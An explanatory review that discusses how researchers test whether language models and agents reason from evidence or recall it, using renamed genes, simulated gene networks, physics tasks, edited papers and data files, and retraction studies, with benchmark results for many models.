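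A model can even give a sensible answer from names alone, without any evidence. In a test from *An auditable agentic pipeline for variant-to-gene prioritisation, validated against orthogonal functional evidence* (2026), a model ranked four genes near a DNA variant linked to LDL cholesterol. Given only the trait and the gene names, in shuffled order, it put APOB first. This was a reasonable guess, because APOB encodes the main protein of LDL particles. The model gave the same ranking after the researchers swapped the evidence between genes. In that run, though, APOB was also listed first and had the highest score, so the model may have followed its position rather than its name.

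### A gene network with nothing to look up

Researchers can avoid familiar names altogether by inventing the system. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *LUCA*, built simulated gene networks, which they call organisms. A standard organism has 20 genes with names like G001, three outside signals that act on the genes, and three measurable traits with labels such as "stress-index". Each gene has an activity *s*, which the simulator updates until the network settles:

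sᵢ = σ(β × (Σ wᵢⱼ × sⱼ + cᵢ + bᵢ)) + noise

The weight *w* is positive if gene *j* activates gene *i* and negative if it inhibits it. The signals contribute *c*, and *b* is the gene's own bias. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply it responds.

An agent experiments by blocking a gene, raising it to its maximum, partly reducing it or activating a signal, and then reads the three traits. With 20 genes, it can run 31 experiments, enough to test every gene once with 11 left over. It also has to predict what happens when two genes change together.

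Some organisms have a hidden fault that pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range. Either a gene is stuck at high or low activity, or a signal is permanently on. The agent must submit a final diagnosis, naming the faulty part and the type of fault, before it can test a rescue, which is an intervention meant to return the abnormal traits to normal. Otherwise, it could try rescues until one worked and infer the fault from that.

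The table shows the results for 20 faulty organisms of medium difficulty. A diagnosis earns half credit if it names the right part but the wrong type of fault. All seven models now have successors.

| | Traits predicted correctly | Diagnosis | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 79% | 20% | 90% |
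| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71% | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Simple program that blocks each gene once | 63% | 10% | 70% |
| Random baseline, no experiments | 40% | 7.5% | 20% |

These numbers may change. In a November 2026 notice, Gogleva and colleagues say that the numbers come from the original version of LUCA and that later fixes address problems affecting some results and comparisons. The researchers had already corrected the rescue score. When only one of the three traits was abnormal, the old score gave two thirds of the marks to an intervention that did nothing. The table uses the corrected score.

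Every model did better at rescue than at diagnosis. In one session on an easier organism, Claude Opus 4.6 ran 21 experiments and concluded that G012 was stuck high, but the real fault was G018, stuck low. Blocking G012 still restored every trait because it compensated for the real fault. Rescue often takes little understanding of the network. The simple program, which adds up the effects of single genes, did better at rescue than three of the language models.

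### Running a test and using its result

A signal that is always on can have the same effects as a gene that is always active. An agent can tell the two apart by activating the suspected signal, since this should change nothing if the signal is already on. Eight organisms had a signal fault, which gave 56 sessions across the seven models. In 36 of them, the agent ran this test before committing to a diagnosis. Yet only one session earned any credit for diagnosis. GPT-4o received half credit in that session because it named the right signal but the wrong type of fault.

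Running the test doesn't show that the agent chose it to separate the two causes, since an agent that routinely activates every signal will run it too. Ignoring the result is consistent with routine testing but doesn't prove it, because an agent could also plan the test well and misread the outcome.

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) examined where diagnosis fails. For 420 sessions on 60 faulty organisms, they simulated every fault the agent could have named and every intervention it could have tried. The available experiments were enough to identify the true fault in 53 of the organisms, so missing evidence explains few of the failures. Running more experiments did not help either. Sessions with more experiments than the model's median had a diagnosis rate of 26%, compared with 29% for the rest.

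For 43 organisms, the starting traits were consistent with at least one rival fault that some experiment could rule out. On these organisms, 24.1% of the agents' experiments separated the true fault from a rival, compared with 19.2% of experiments picked at random. The agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30% of those sessions. The 91% is weak evidence of good planning, because at 19.2% per experiment, ten random choices would include at least one such experiment about 88% of the time.

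When agents pushed the causal gene both up and down, they correctly identified it as the cause 71% of the time, compared with 4% when they pushed it in only one direction. Testing in both directions may make the cause easier to recognise, or agents may do it mainly when they already suspect the right gene.

The researchers then gave all seven models the same records of past investigations, with a median of 22 experiments each, and asked which of two faults was present. When the records included the trait values each fault predicted for every experiment, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time. Without those predictions, they were right 51% to 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models could find the decisive result in a long record and interpret it, but they had trouble working out what each fault implied.

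A reasoned proposal depends on that same step, but the step is harder in LUCA because the model has to infer a hidden network from a couple of dozen experiments. In the example of the drug that halves a protein, the rate equation gives both predictions directly. A model could therefore fail in LUCA and still derive the half-lives correctly.

Models also read too much into uninformative results. When the predicted values for two faults were almost the same, the models recognised in only 30% to 53% of cases that the result could not distinguish between them. Otherwise they usually chose the fault whose predicted value was closer to the result. A researcher would make the same mistake by treating a slightly fainter band on the Western blot of settled cells as evidence for faster degradation.

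### Whether the invented names mattered

To check whether the codes affected LUCA's results, Gogleva and colleagues gave the same networks real human gene names, including TP53 and BRCA1. They ran 320 prediction sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.1, all on healthy organisms. Real names made no measurable difference, and no average score changed by more than 5.8 percentage points. Telling the models they could draw on biological knowledge didn't help either.

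This result is unsurprising because the simulator connects the genes at random and the researchers then assign the names at random. A gene labelled TP53 is no more likely to behave like the real TP53 than a gene labelled G001, so knowing what TP53 does in human cells can't help a model predict this network. That knowledge could still mislead the model, and the result is mild evidence that it didn't. But the experiment couldn't reveal a habit of pairing TP53 with a particular assay, because every gene had the same short list of interventions.

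In a separate check, the researchers reversed every regulatory sign, so activation became inhibition and vice versa, similar to the altered laws in the physics worlds. Prediction scores were statistically unchanged for six of the seven models, and GPT-4o did better on the reversed networks (73% against 66%), which reliance on textbook biology would not explain. With only 20 pairs of organisms, the check can't rule out differences of about 15 points in either direction. It also didn't cover diagnosis.

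The reversal is a fairly mild alteration. Real genes inhibit as well as activate each other, and about 30% of the links in the original networks were already inhibiting. Reversing the links raises that share to about 70%, which is unusual but biologically possible. A model that relied on general knowledge of gene networks might do equally well on both versions.

### Removing information one layer at a time

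Hidden names matter more when the real names carry true information. In *PhysGym*, Chen and colleagues measured this with 97 physics problems. The agent chooses values for the inputs, reads the output and tries to find the equation that connects them, with up to 100 experiments. Each problem comes in four levels:

- **Level 1:** the agent sees a description of the physical situation, along with the name and meaning of every variable.
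- **Level 2:** the description of the situation is gone.
- **Level 3:** the meanings of the variables are gone too, but their usual symbols remain, such as *m* for mass.
- **Level 4:** generic labels such as var_1 replace the symbols.

| Problems solved | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 49.5% | 36.1% | 30.9% |
| o4-mini | 62.9% | 41.2% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
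| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7% | 20.6% | 21.6% | 12.4% |

For Gemini and o4-mini, most of the drop comes before the symbols are removed. With the symbols gone, Gemini solved five fewer problems out of 97 and o4-mini four fewer. Claude solved nine fewer, although the fuller descriptions had barely helped it. All three models date from 2025.

The large fall from level 1 does not measure recall. Chen and colleagues point out that a solver with the full description could in theory derive the equation without any experiment. A model that did so would be reasoning from physics, but it too would lose its starting point at level 2. The levels therefore separate problems a model can solve using the description from those that require measurement, but they do not separate remembered equations from derived ones.

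In successful runs, Gemini's average number of experiments rose from 10.6 at level 1 to 20.6 at level 4, and o4-mini's rose from 7.2 to 20.1. Both models seem to have used measurements to make up for missing information, though the averages cover different problems at each level. Neither model solved problems with ten or more variables except at level 1.

However, a model sometimes solved a problem with less information but not with more. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't use prior knowledge consistently. A familiar description may have suggested the wrong equation, but chance could also explain some of these cases, since a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

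### What a code takes away

Hiding a protein's name removes information that a good scientist would use. A biologist who reads "p53" knows that this protein often lasts well under an hour in unstressed cells, and would take samples every few minutes. If the half-life is 30 minutes, less than 0.01% remains after eight hours, so a chase that starts sampling then would find almost nothing under either explanation. Neither a biologist nor a model could infer this short lifetime from the label "G001".

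Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, measured how such losses affected five older models on eleven general benchmarks. They replaced names of people, places and other specifics with numbered codes, and accuracy usually fell. In a question about solar eclipses, the codes hid the words "Earth" and "Sun", and a model that had answered correctly switched to a wrong option. The largest drop was GPT-4o mini's, from 80% to 32%, on a benchmark where models answer from supplied documents. Memory from training should matter least on such a task, so lost recall is unlikely to explain the drop.

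The type of code also matters. On a test of multi-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini scored 70% with a distinct code for each name, 58% with general labels such as "city" in place of the names, and 52% with the names blacked out. Distinct codes let the model keep track of who did what. Telling the model that the names had been anonymised made no consistent difference.

In *GenoMorph*, Halder, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) hid gene names behind codes in a test of disease prediction, and GPT-4o's score fell from 61% to 13%. They plausibly attribute such falls to memorised links between genes and diseases, but GPT-4o received only text, and without the names it had little left to reason from. Their own system, which also reads the DNA sequence, still reached 95%. However, each gene kept the same code in the training and test data, so a system trained on those codes could learn that "gene_1" goes with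 a certain disease, just as other models learned it for BRCA1. Testers can prevent this by assigning new codes for every problem.

Even when renaming removes no useful facts, the score can fall for reasons unrelated to memory. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found consistent losses after hiding the names in code, and *LLM-ACES* (2026) found that a model recovered equations less accurately from the same numbers when the variables had generic labels. In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes. They used TLA+, a language for specifying how a software system may behave, because a program can check whether a renamed specification still describes the same behaviour.

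Renaming lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 28% to 18%, probably in large part because the grader required exact names that the task description often left out. A model could guess a conventional name, but not the random string that replaced it. When Bisharat and colleagues graded 90 of the tasks by behaviour instead, the scores were 38% before renaming and 35% after, a difference small enough to be chance. They also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder, on half the tasks, and renaming still lowered its score by 4.9 points on the tasks left out of that training. Unfamiliar names can apparently make a task harder even when a model has not memorised the answer, so a drop after renaming is not necessarily the sign of memorisation that many researchers would take it for. However, Qwen2.5-Coder may have seen some of the tasks in its original training.

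An improvement after renaming is easier to interpret, because replacing a name with a code adds no knowledge about the subject. Deußer and colleagues found that four of the five models they tested improved on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, possibly because the original names had prompted false associations. In biology, Zhang and Li found that agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs with hidden gene names, compared with 58% with real ones.

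A tester could look for such an improvement in assay proposals by choosing a problem where the stock assay is wrong. Suppose a drug lowers p53 by reducing either transcription or translation, so that the right answer is to measure the messenger RNA. The tester writes two prompts with the same facts, including the half-life, and changes only the name, from p53 to G001. If the model repeatedly proposes the stock chase assay for p53 and the RNA measurement for G001, the name determined its choice.

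But a model that proposes the chase under both names may still be recalling it, because the prompt contains other cues, such as the phrase "protein level" or the half-life.

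## Altering the papers the model is given

Besides renaming the protein, a tester can change the evidence about the assay. In a perturbed-literature probe, the tester gives the model a few papers and a description of the problem, and asks it to propose an experiment. The tester then edits some of the papers, makes the same request in a fresh session, and compares the proposals.

Researchers have inserted errors into papers to see whether models notice them, and have given models documents that contradict what the models learned in training. No one appears to have published a study that gives a model edited papers and then asks it to propose an experiment. The probe described here is therefore a proposed design, and the published work only suggests how parts of it might turn out.

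### Four edits to one set of papers

The problem is again to find out whether a drug halves the amount of a protein by slowing its synthesis or by speeding its degradation. The tester writes six short papers about the type of cell involved. One validates the cycloheximide chase by showing that cells given cycloheximide build almost no radioactive methionine into new protein. Another reports that the drug halves the protein, and the other four describe unrelated work on the same cells. Given these papers, the chase is a good choice of experiment.

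| Edit | Change to the papers | Good response | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null edit | New author names and reworded sentences | The same proposal | A different experiment |
| Withdrawal | The validation of the chase disappears | The chase, plus a check that cycloheximide stops synthesis in these cells | The chase without a check |
| Reversal | The validation paper now reports that cells given cycloheximide kept making protein | The chase with the same check, or an experiment that needs no inhibitor | The chase without a check |
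| Popularity edit | The four unrelated papers now use Western blots of settled cells | The same proposal | A Western blot of settled cells |

Withdrawing the validation paper doesn't require a new assay, because cycloheximide stops protein synthesis in most cells and a model may know that without the paper. To remove all the support for the inhibitor, the tester could replace cycloheximide with an invented one that only the validation paper describes. Without that paper, a good proposal would test the invented inhibitor before relying on it.

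Models often fail to keep a correct answer that has lost only part of its support. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. After the models had all answered correctly, they withdrew the priority. The models were then right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% when it should stay because the same candidate also had the highest score. Writing out brief reasoning raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. A tester who used only withdrawals that call for a new answer would have rated these models as good at following the evidence.

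Park and colleagues announced each withdrawal. In the probe, the tester can also delete the validation without saying so, which may be harder to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Seven errors got past every reviewer, and all seven were deletions.

The popularity edit tests whether the model copies the most common method in the supplied papers. A Western blot of settled cells can't distinguish between the two explanations, however many papers use it. The four papers should describe different studies, because *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models give exact repetitions much less weight.

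Some evidence suggests that models mistake common practice for good design. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, built 1,858 pairs of machine-learning experiments, each with an original design from a published paper and a copy with one added flaw. To be marked correct, a model had to pick the sounder design in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. In the reasoning behind wrong choices, Ebadian and colleagues found models defending a flawed design by saying it followed standard practice. These models were judging designs, though, and may not make the same mistake when they propose their own.

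### When it is rational to keep the standard assay

Whether the reversal should change the choice of assay depends on how much one paper can prove. Suppose a researcher is 99% sure that cycloheximide stops synthesis in these cells, so the odds are 99 to 1 that it works. The edited paper reports that it fails. A real failure would make such a report likely, but so might a spoiled batch of the inhibitor, too low a dose or mislabelled cells. If the report is ten times likelier when cycloheximide fails than when it works, Bayes' rule gives

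odds that it works = 99 × 1/10 = 9.9 to 1.

Cycloheximide still has about a 91% chance of working, so a good proposal can keep the chase. It should also include a control, such as a dish of cells given both cycloheximide and radioactive methionine. If the cells still build the methionine into protein, the chase can't be trusted.

By the earlier figures, the chase yields 0.53 bits if cycloheximide works and nothing if it fails. With a 91% chance that it works, the expected yield is about 0.43 bits for the chase alone and 0.48 with a perfectly reliable control. The control also guards against mistaking faster degradation for slower synthesis, which is an easy mistake to make with a cycloheximide chase on Cox1.

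A proposer could also avoid the doubt by feeding the cells radioactive methionine for half an hour without any inhibitor, so the tester should accept that answer too.

Enough further reports would justify abandoning the pursuit. A second independent report as strong as the first brings the odds to about even, and a third makes failure about ten times more likely than success. A tester can therefore add reports one at a time and record when the model switches. The reports must be independent, because three papers that all used the same mislabelled cells would together count for little more than one. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) warn in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* that treating reports with a shared source as independent can count the same evidence twice.

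The starting odds are also open to dispute. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that models learn from a literature that leaves out many failed experiments. In psychology, by his rough estimate, papers present about 92% of their hypotheses as successful, while only about 36% of the findings in a large replication project held up. If laboratories seldom publish failed uses of cycloheximide, a model may be too confident that it works. Someone who starts at 9 to 1 instead of 99 to 1 would be at roughly even odds after a single report. The tester should therefore use separate sessions to ask the model, before and after it reads the paper, how likely cycloheximide is to work, and then check whether the proposal fits the model's odds.

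A model's odds may also move too far. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models hypotheses from biology, such as that a drug lowers a gene's activity in a certain cell line, and revealed related results one at a time. They measured each change of belief as a weight of evidence:

weight in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(odds after / odds before)

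On this scale, the starting odds of 99 to 1 are worth about 20 decibans in favour of cycloheximide, and the report is worth 10 against it. Igoe and colleagues found that every model they tested tended to change its odds by more than the outcomes justified. A model they had trained to give accurate probabilities had the smallest error. A model that gave the cycloheximide report twice its proper weight would reach even odds, and might drop an assay that still had a 91% chance of working.

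Accurate beliefs did not guarantee good choices either. When Igoe and colleagues asked their trained model directly which experiment to run next, it did no better than the other models they prompted, but it did much better when a program used its probabilities to calculate expected information gain. A model could therefore judge the cycloheximide report correctly and still fail to use that judgement in its proposal.

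If the prompt states as an established fact that cycloheximide does not stop protein synthesis in these cells, this weighing no longer applies. The cycloheximide chase then provides 0 bits of information, so keeping it in the proposal is a mistake.

Testers should run both versions, because together they help separate recall from reasonable doubt. A model that keeps the chase after one contrary paper but drops it after the stated fact is behaving like a careful reader with a strong expectation. A model that keeps the chase in both versions, yet can answer a factual question about the inhibitor in these cells, is probably recalling the assay. A model that drops the chase in both may have started with less confidence in cycloheximide, or it may accept whatever it reads.

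### Scoring the proposals

Because the chase can be a good answer to all four edits, the name of the assay isn't enough for a score. The tester should sort each proposal into one of five groups:

- the chase without a check on cycloheximide
- the chase with a check
- another experiment that separates the explanations
- an experiment that doesn't separate them
- a statement that the papers don't support a choice

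The tester should also record whether the model mentions the altered evidence, because a model that never mentions it can make the same proposal as one that considers and rejects it. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) similarly records whether models defer to a false text, push back, or show signs of recognising the conflict. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict known biology, but in the edited-data experiments in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict.

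The score for each edit is the change in how often a group occurs. After the reversal, for example, the share of chases with a check should rise. A careful model may already include the check when given the original papers, which leaves little room for a rise. The tester can then learn more from the version that states the failure as fact.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) offers a way to handle small changes. It edits prompts and measures how often a behaviour occurs before and after. It counts an edit as having an effect if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moves by at most 15. Changes in between count as neither.

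Chance alone can produce sizeable changes. If a model leaves out the check in 90% of runs with the original papers and 60% after the reversal, the 30-point difference would have a margin of error of about 25 points either way with 20 runs of each version, and about 11 points with 100 runs of each. The tester also needs several different problems, because repeating one problem shows only how the model handles that problem.

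### Whether models notice edited papers

The closest published work to this design is *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025). Dycke and Gurevych took 133 papers from artificial intelligence and language-processing conferences and used language models to make 931 edited versions. Of these, 540 had harmless edits, such as British spelling, a few typos or a different layout. The other 391 had edits that damaged the paper's logic. Some of these edits presented a correlation as a cause. Others added a result to the conclusion that the experiments had not produced, or weakened a strong result until it no longer supported the conclusion drawn from it.

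Dycke and Gurevych gave the original and edited papers to automatic reviewers built on models such as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. They measured how many comments concerned the soundness of the research, what share of the comments were positive, and what score the paper received. For every reviewer, the damaging edits changed these measures no more than the harmless ones did, within statistical error.

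Two checks support the method. Human annotators judged that about 90% of the damaging edits they examined made the paper less sound. Dycke and Gurevych also created an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered its score, and their statistics clearly detected the difference.

A reviewer may still catch a few of the flaws without this showing in the averages. *ProReviewer* (2026) counted detections directly on 115 of the damaged papers, and the best system mentioned the planted error in 27% of them. Some of the errors missing from that system's final reviews did appear in its working notes. A model in the perturbed-literature probe could likewise notice that cycloheximide fails but not mention it in its proposal.

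Newer models find more errors when the task is to look for them. The best system in Litvak's test, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst caught 30, though Litvak did not measure false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors in recent astrophysics and machine learning papers, and found that three leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points in the share they detected. The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence about any particular model today.

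A reviewer looks for faults, but a model asked to propose an experiment may accept the papers as given. Ebadian and colleagues found that, on their harder pairs, models did better when the prompt disclosed that one of the two designs contained a flaw. A tester can make the same comparison by asking the model, in a separate session, whether anything in the papers casts doubt on the chase. If the model finds the problem there but ignores it when proposing an experiment, it can interpret the evidence but did not use it.

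The harmless edits also matter for the probe. Dycke and Gurevych compared reviews of original papers with reviews of harmlessly edited ones and found that 27% to 57% of distinct statements appeared in both, depending on the reviewer. If proposals vary as much, a tester who used only the original and reversed papers could mistake ordinary variation for a response to the evidence.

### Papers that contradict what the model learned

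Published estimates vary widely on how often models follow a text that contradicts their training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments. In one, researchers replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. In the other, models received fluent passages written to support a wrong answer and changed their answers about 96% of the time. The suggested explanation is that a passage with a swapped name still contains details that fit the original name.

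The reversal in the probe could fail for the same reason. If the tester changes only the sentence that reports the result, the methods, figures and discussion will still imply that cycloheximide worked. A model that keeps the chase might then be responding sensibly to an inconsistent paper. The tester should rewrite the whole paper so that its parts agree.

The instructions also affect which source a model should rely on. A model told to answer only from a document should follow it, but a model asked to use its own knowledge should not adopt a document's false claims. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between the two sources had little effect on tasks that required little knowledge. On tasks that called for the model's own knowledge, models relied more on that knowledge when the supplied passage was less plausible. Designing an experiment usually requires both sources, so the prompt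 should tell the model to weigh the papers against its own knowledge.

Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, tested this kind of weighing with invented biology reports. In their puzzle, a copying accident may have swapped every increase and decrease in the records of some of 12 laboratories. Pairs of laboratories had run the same experiments, so a model could compare their reports to work out whose records were wrong. One answer satisfied 23 of the 24 constraints, while another satisfied only 22 but fitted expected biology better.

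Claude Opus 5 found the better-supported answer in 27% of cases and chose the biologically expected one in 71%. Zeevi and colleagues then reversed both reports of selected experiments, so that biological expectations no longer favored the wrong answer but the logical puzzle stayed the same. Claude's success rate rose to 79%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 65% to 77%, a difference that could be due to chance.

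The two answers differed by only one constraint, and Zeevi and colleagues don't claim that following the constraints is always better science. But the prompt allowed for one inconsistent comparison and the biologically expected answer required two, so prior knowledge justifies that answer less than it would justify doubting a single surprising paper. Claude may also have failed to see which reports belonged together. It succeeded in 44% of cases when asked to put the evidence in formal terms, and in 92% when one more sentence explained that two laboratories had performed each experiment. The reports were synthetic and a model had supplied the expected directions, so the effect may not be the same size in real papers.

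In the probe, the equivalent risk is that a model may not connect "the cells" in a report to the cells in the question, so the edited paper and the prompt should use the same name for the cell type.

### Retracted papers

The probe imitates real withdrawals, such as a journal's retraction of the paper that validated an assay. Models often don't know about these retractions. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without internet access about 161 well-known retracted papers. In 82% to 88% of cases, they wrongly answered that the paper had not been retracted.

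The models' training data may be part of the reason. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched peS2o, a large collection of scientific text, for retracted papers and found about 48% of those in health and biology. For 79% of a sample of these, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

Tools that can search for papers also miss retractions. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine tools in mid-2025 with five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 5 did best, with fully correct answers for eight papers, while three tools designed for research had none. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took conclusions about stem cells from 93 retracted papers and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on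 retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in just over 60% of those.

A tester who wants to use a retraction as an edit should state both the retraction and the reason for it in the prompt. Among the retracted papers that matched the peS2o collection, the notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% and duplicate publication for 10%. If the paper validating the chase were retracted because the same experiment had been published twice, the evidence that cycloheximide works would be much the same as before, whereas a retraction for invented data would remove that evidence. A model that adds a check on cycloheximide only when the data were invented is using the reason for the retraction, while one that responds the same way to both may be reacting to the word "retracted".

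## Altering the data or the results that come back

A model can read the changed conclusion in an edited paper, but it has to analyse the numbers to find the change in an edited data file. Researchers have used edited data to test agents that answer questions about data, and related edits to test agents that choose a series of experiments.

### Three versions of each data file

Zhang and Li, who proved that a single run cannot show whether an answer follows the evidence, also tested working agents. They used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark built on published single-cell studies, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. A single statistic could decide only 22 of BAISBench's 193 questions, and they excluded four of those because the original data did not support the official answer. They also used four problems from GeneBench-Pro, which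 uses synthetic genetic data with known answers.

For each question, they made three edited versions of the data and checked each with the deciding statistic, fixed in advance. The null edit shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed the cells and donors. The withdrawal deleted the gene in question, removed the cells needed for a comparison, or made the options equal. The reversal, for example, swapped the values of two genes or removed enough cells of one type that another became the most common.

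The agents ran in three set-ups: Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are general coding agents, and Biomni, a biomedical research agent. Every run started fresh, without web access. The table's last column shows what Zhang and Li call evidence-grounded accuracy. An answer counts only if it is correct on the original data, the agent changes it or reports the gap after the withdrawal, and the agent switches to the newly supported option after the reversal.

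| Agent, 18 single-cell questions | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed the reversal | Correct and responded to both edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni with Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

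On average, the three models in Claude Code were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% without it, but only 41% of their answers were both correct and responded to both edits. Chance variation does not explain the gap, because their answers matched after a null edit in 98% of cases, as often as in two runs on the same file.

Agents often noticed a withdrawal without acting on it. In 35% of the Claude runs, the agent reported that the data could not settle the question, yet it still chose the official answer in 84% of those runs. The format encouraged this by requiring the agent to pick one of the options. After a reversal, the new data did support an option, but the agent kept the old answer in 30% of the Claude runs.

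Haiku was the least accurate model and responded best to the edits, but this ranking is uncertain. With 18 questions, the 95% interval for how often Opus follows a reversal runs from 39% to 80%. Part of Haiku's lead came from changing its answer after a withdrawal without saying that anything was missing. When Zhang and Li required an explicit statement, every agent's rate fell to between 17% and 28%.

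### Three routes to the same answer

One question asks which gene was used to identify endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the official answer is PECAM1. The statistic is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and PECAM1 scores highest. The withdrawal deletes PECAM1 from the file. The reversal swaps the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so PAX7 scores highest.

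All 16 runs answered PECAM1 on the original data. Zhang and Li sorted them by what the same agent did with the edited files.

| Route | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived | Chose PECAM1 but reported that the data did not support an answer | PAX7 | 3, all by Haiku 4.5 |
| Eliminated | Chose PECAM1 without reporting this | PAX7 | 2, both by GPT-5.6 Terra |
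| Recalled | Chose PECAM1 without reporting this | PECAM1 | 11, by all the other agents and GPT-5.6 Terra |

Elimination works here because the other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types, such as muscle. An agent can rule them out and choose PECAM1 without any measurement of it. Across all questions, fewer than half of the correct runs followed the derived pattern, about a fifth followed the elimination pattern, and a similar share followed the recall pattern. An agent in the bottom row may have analysed the data and then rejected the result.

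Rejecting the result is defensible here, because the question is which marker researchers used, and they used PECAM1 regardless of what the altered file contains. A biologist who saw PAX7, a muscle stem cell gene, expressed in blood vessels would also suspect a labelling error. But these doubts cannot explain most of the cases where agents rejected altered results. When the reversal only changed the proportions of cell types, which looks biologically ordinary, agents followed it in 67% of runs, not much more than the 61% overall.

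### The same data without gene names

An agent may keep the old answer because it cannot find the new pattern, or because it finds the pattern but gives more weight to its prior beliefs. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a code in the data and text of ten questions. The numbers stayed the same, and the deciding statistic supported the same option in each version.

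| Three Claude models, ten questions | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed the reversal | 58% | 93% |
| Correct and responded to both edits | 39% | 69% |

With codes, the agents followed the reversed pattern far more often, although the analysis was at least as hard as before. They had therefore not lacked the skill to find it. Their accuracy with the original data hardly changed, while their accuracy without data fell almost to the level of guessing, so they did not need remembered biology to get the original answers right. The two GPT models changed in the same way. Evidently, prior knowledge had interfered with the agents' use of data they were able to analyse.

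Claude Sonnet 5 described this happening in a separate question about the eye. The gene RHO is normally active in rod cells, but the reversal moved its activity to cone cells. The agent correctly found that RHO was most active in the cones, decided that the column must be mislabelled, and answered "rods" from its knowledge of biology.

Codes also remove the reason for suspicion, because an agent has no grounds to find it odd that a gene called G21386 is active in blood vessels. The rise to 93% may therefore come from removing stubborn recall, sensible distrust of strange data, or both. Another comparison gives less support to the idea that prior knowledge competes with the data. If it did, agents should have followed reversals less often in runs where they had answered correctly without data, but they followed them in 62% of those runs and 57% of the others. However, these two groups of runs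 involve different questions, while the test with codes changes only the names.

Hiding the names had less effect when evidence was withdrawn. Agents still earned 52% of the marks, down from 79%. They looked up the three remaining genes, found that none fitted, and chose the missing one.

The synthetic genetics problems give the agents little to remember, and each reversal changes the true answer in a known way. For example, one problem compares the strength of a loop in folded DNA between patients and controls, so swapping the two groups should change the sign of the difference. The Claude agents' answers changed correctly in 53% of cases, and two runs on unchanged data agreed in 47%, so the agents seem to have followed the evidence about as well as their inconsistent analysis allowed. Many of their answers were wrong even on the original data, where Opus 5.5 passed 42% of the time, Sonnet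 5 passed 17% and Haiku 4.5 never passed.

### Scores that reward the old answer

A benchmark that still uses its original answer key will mark an agent down for following reversed data. Zhang and Li measured how often a run that followed a reversal scored higher than one that did not, counting ties as half. This figure would be near 1 for a good score and 0.5 for a score unaffected by the difference. For the benchmark's own score, it was 0.11.

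Model judges were no better, with 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.10 for GPT-5.6 Sol. They read the question, the official answer and a shortened record of the agent's work, including any statement that evidence was missing. The agents' own reports were more informative. After a reversal, agents claimed that the data fully supported their answer in 84% of the runs where they followed the data, compared with 13% of the runs where they kept the old answer.

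Each of three repairs fixed part of the problem.

| Repair | Improvement | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Add the option "the provided data are insufficient" | Marks for the old answer after a withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%, and no agent chose the option on intact data | Marks for the old answer after a reversal fell less, from 30% to 21% |
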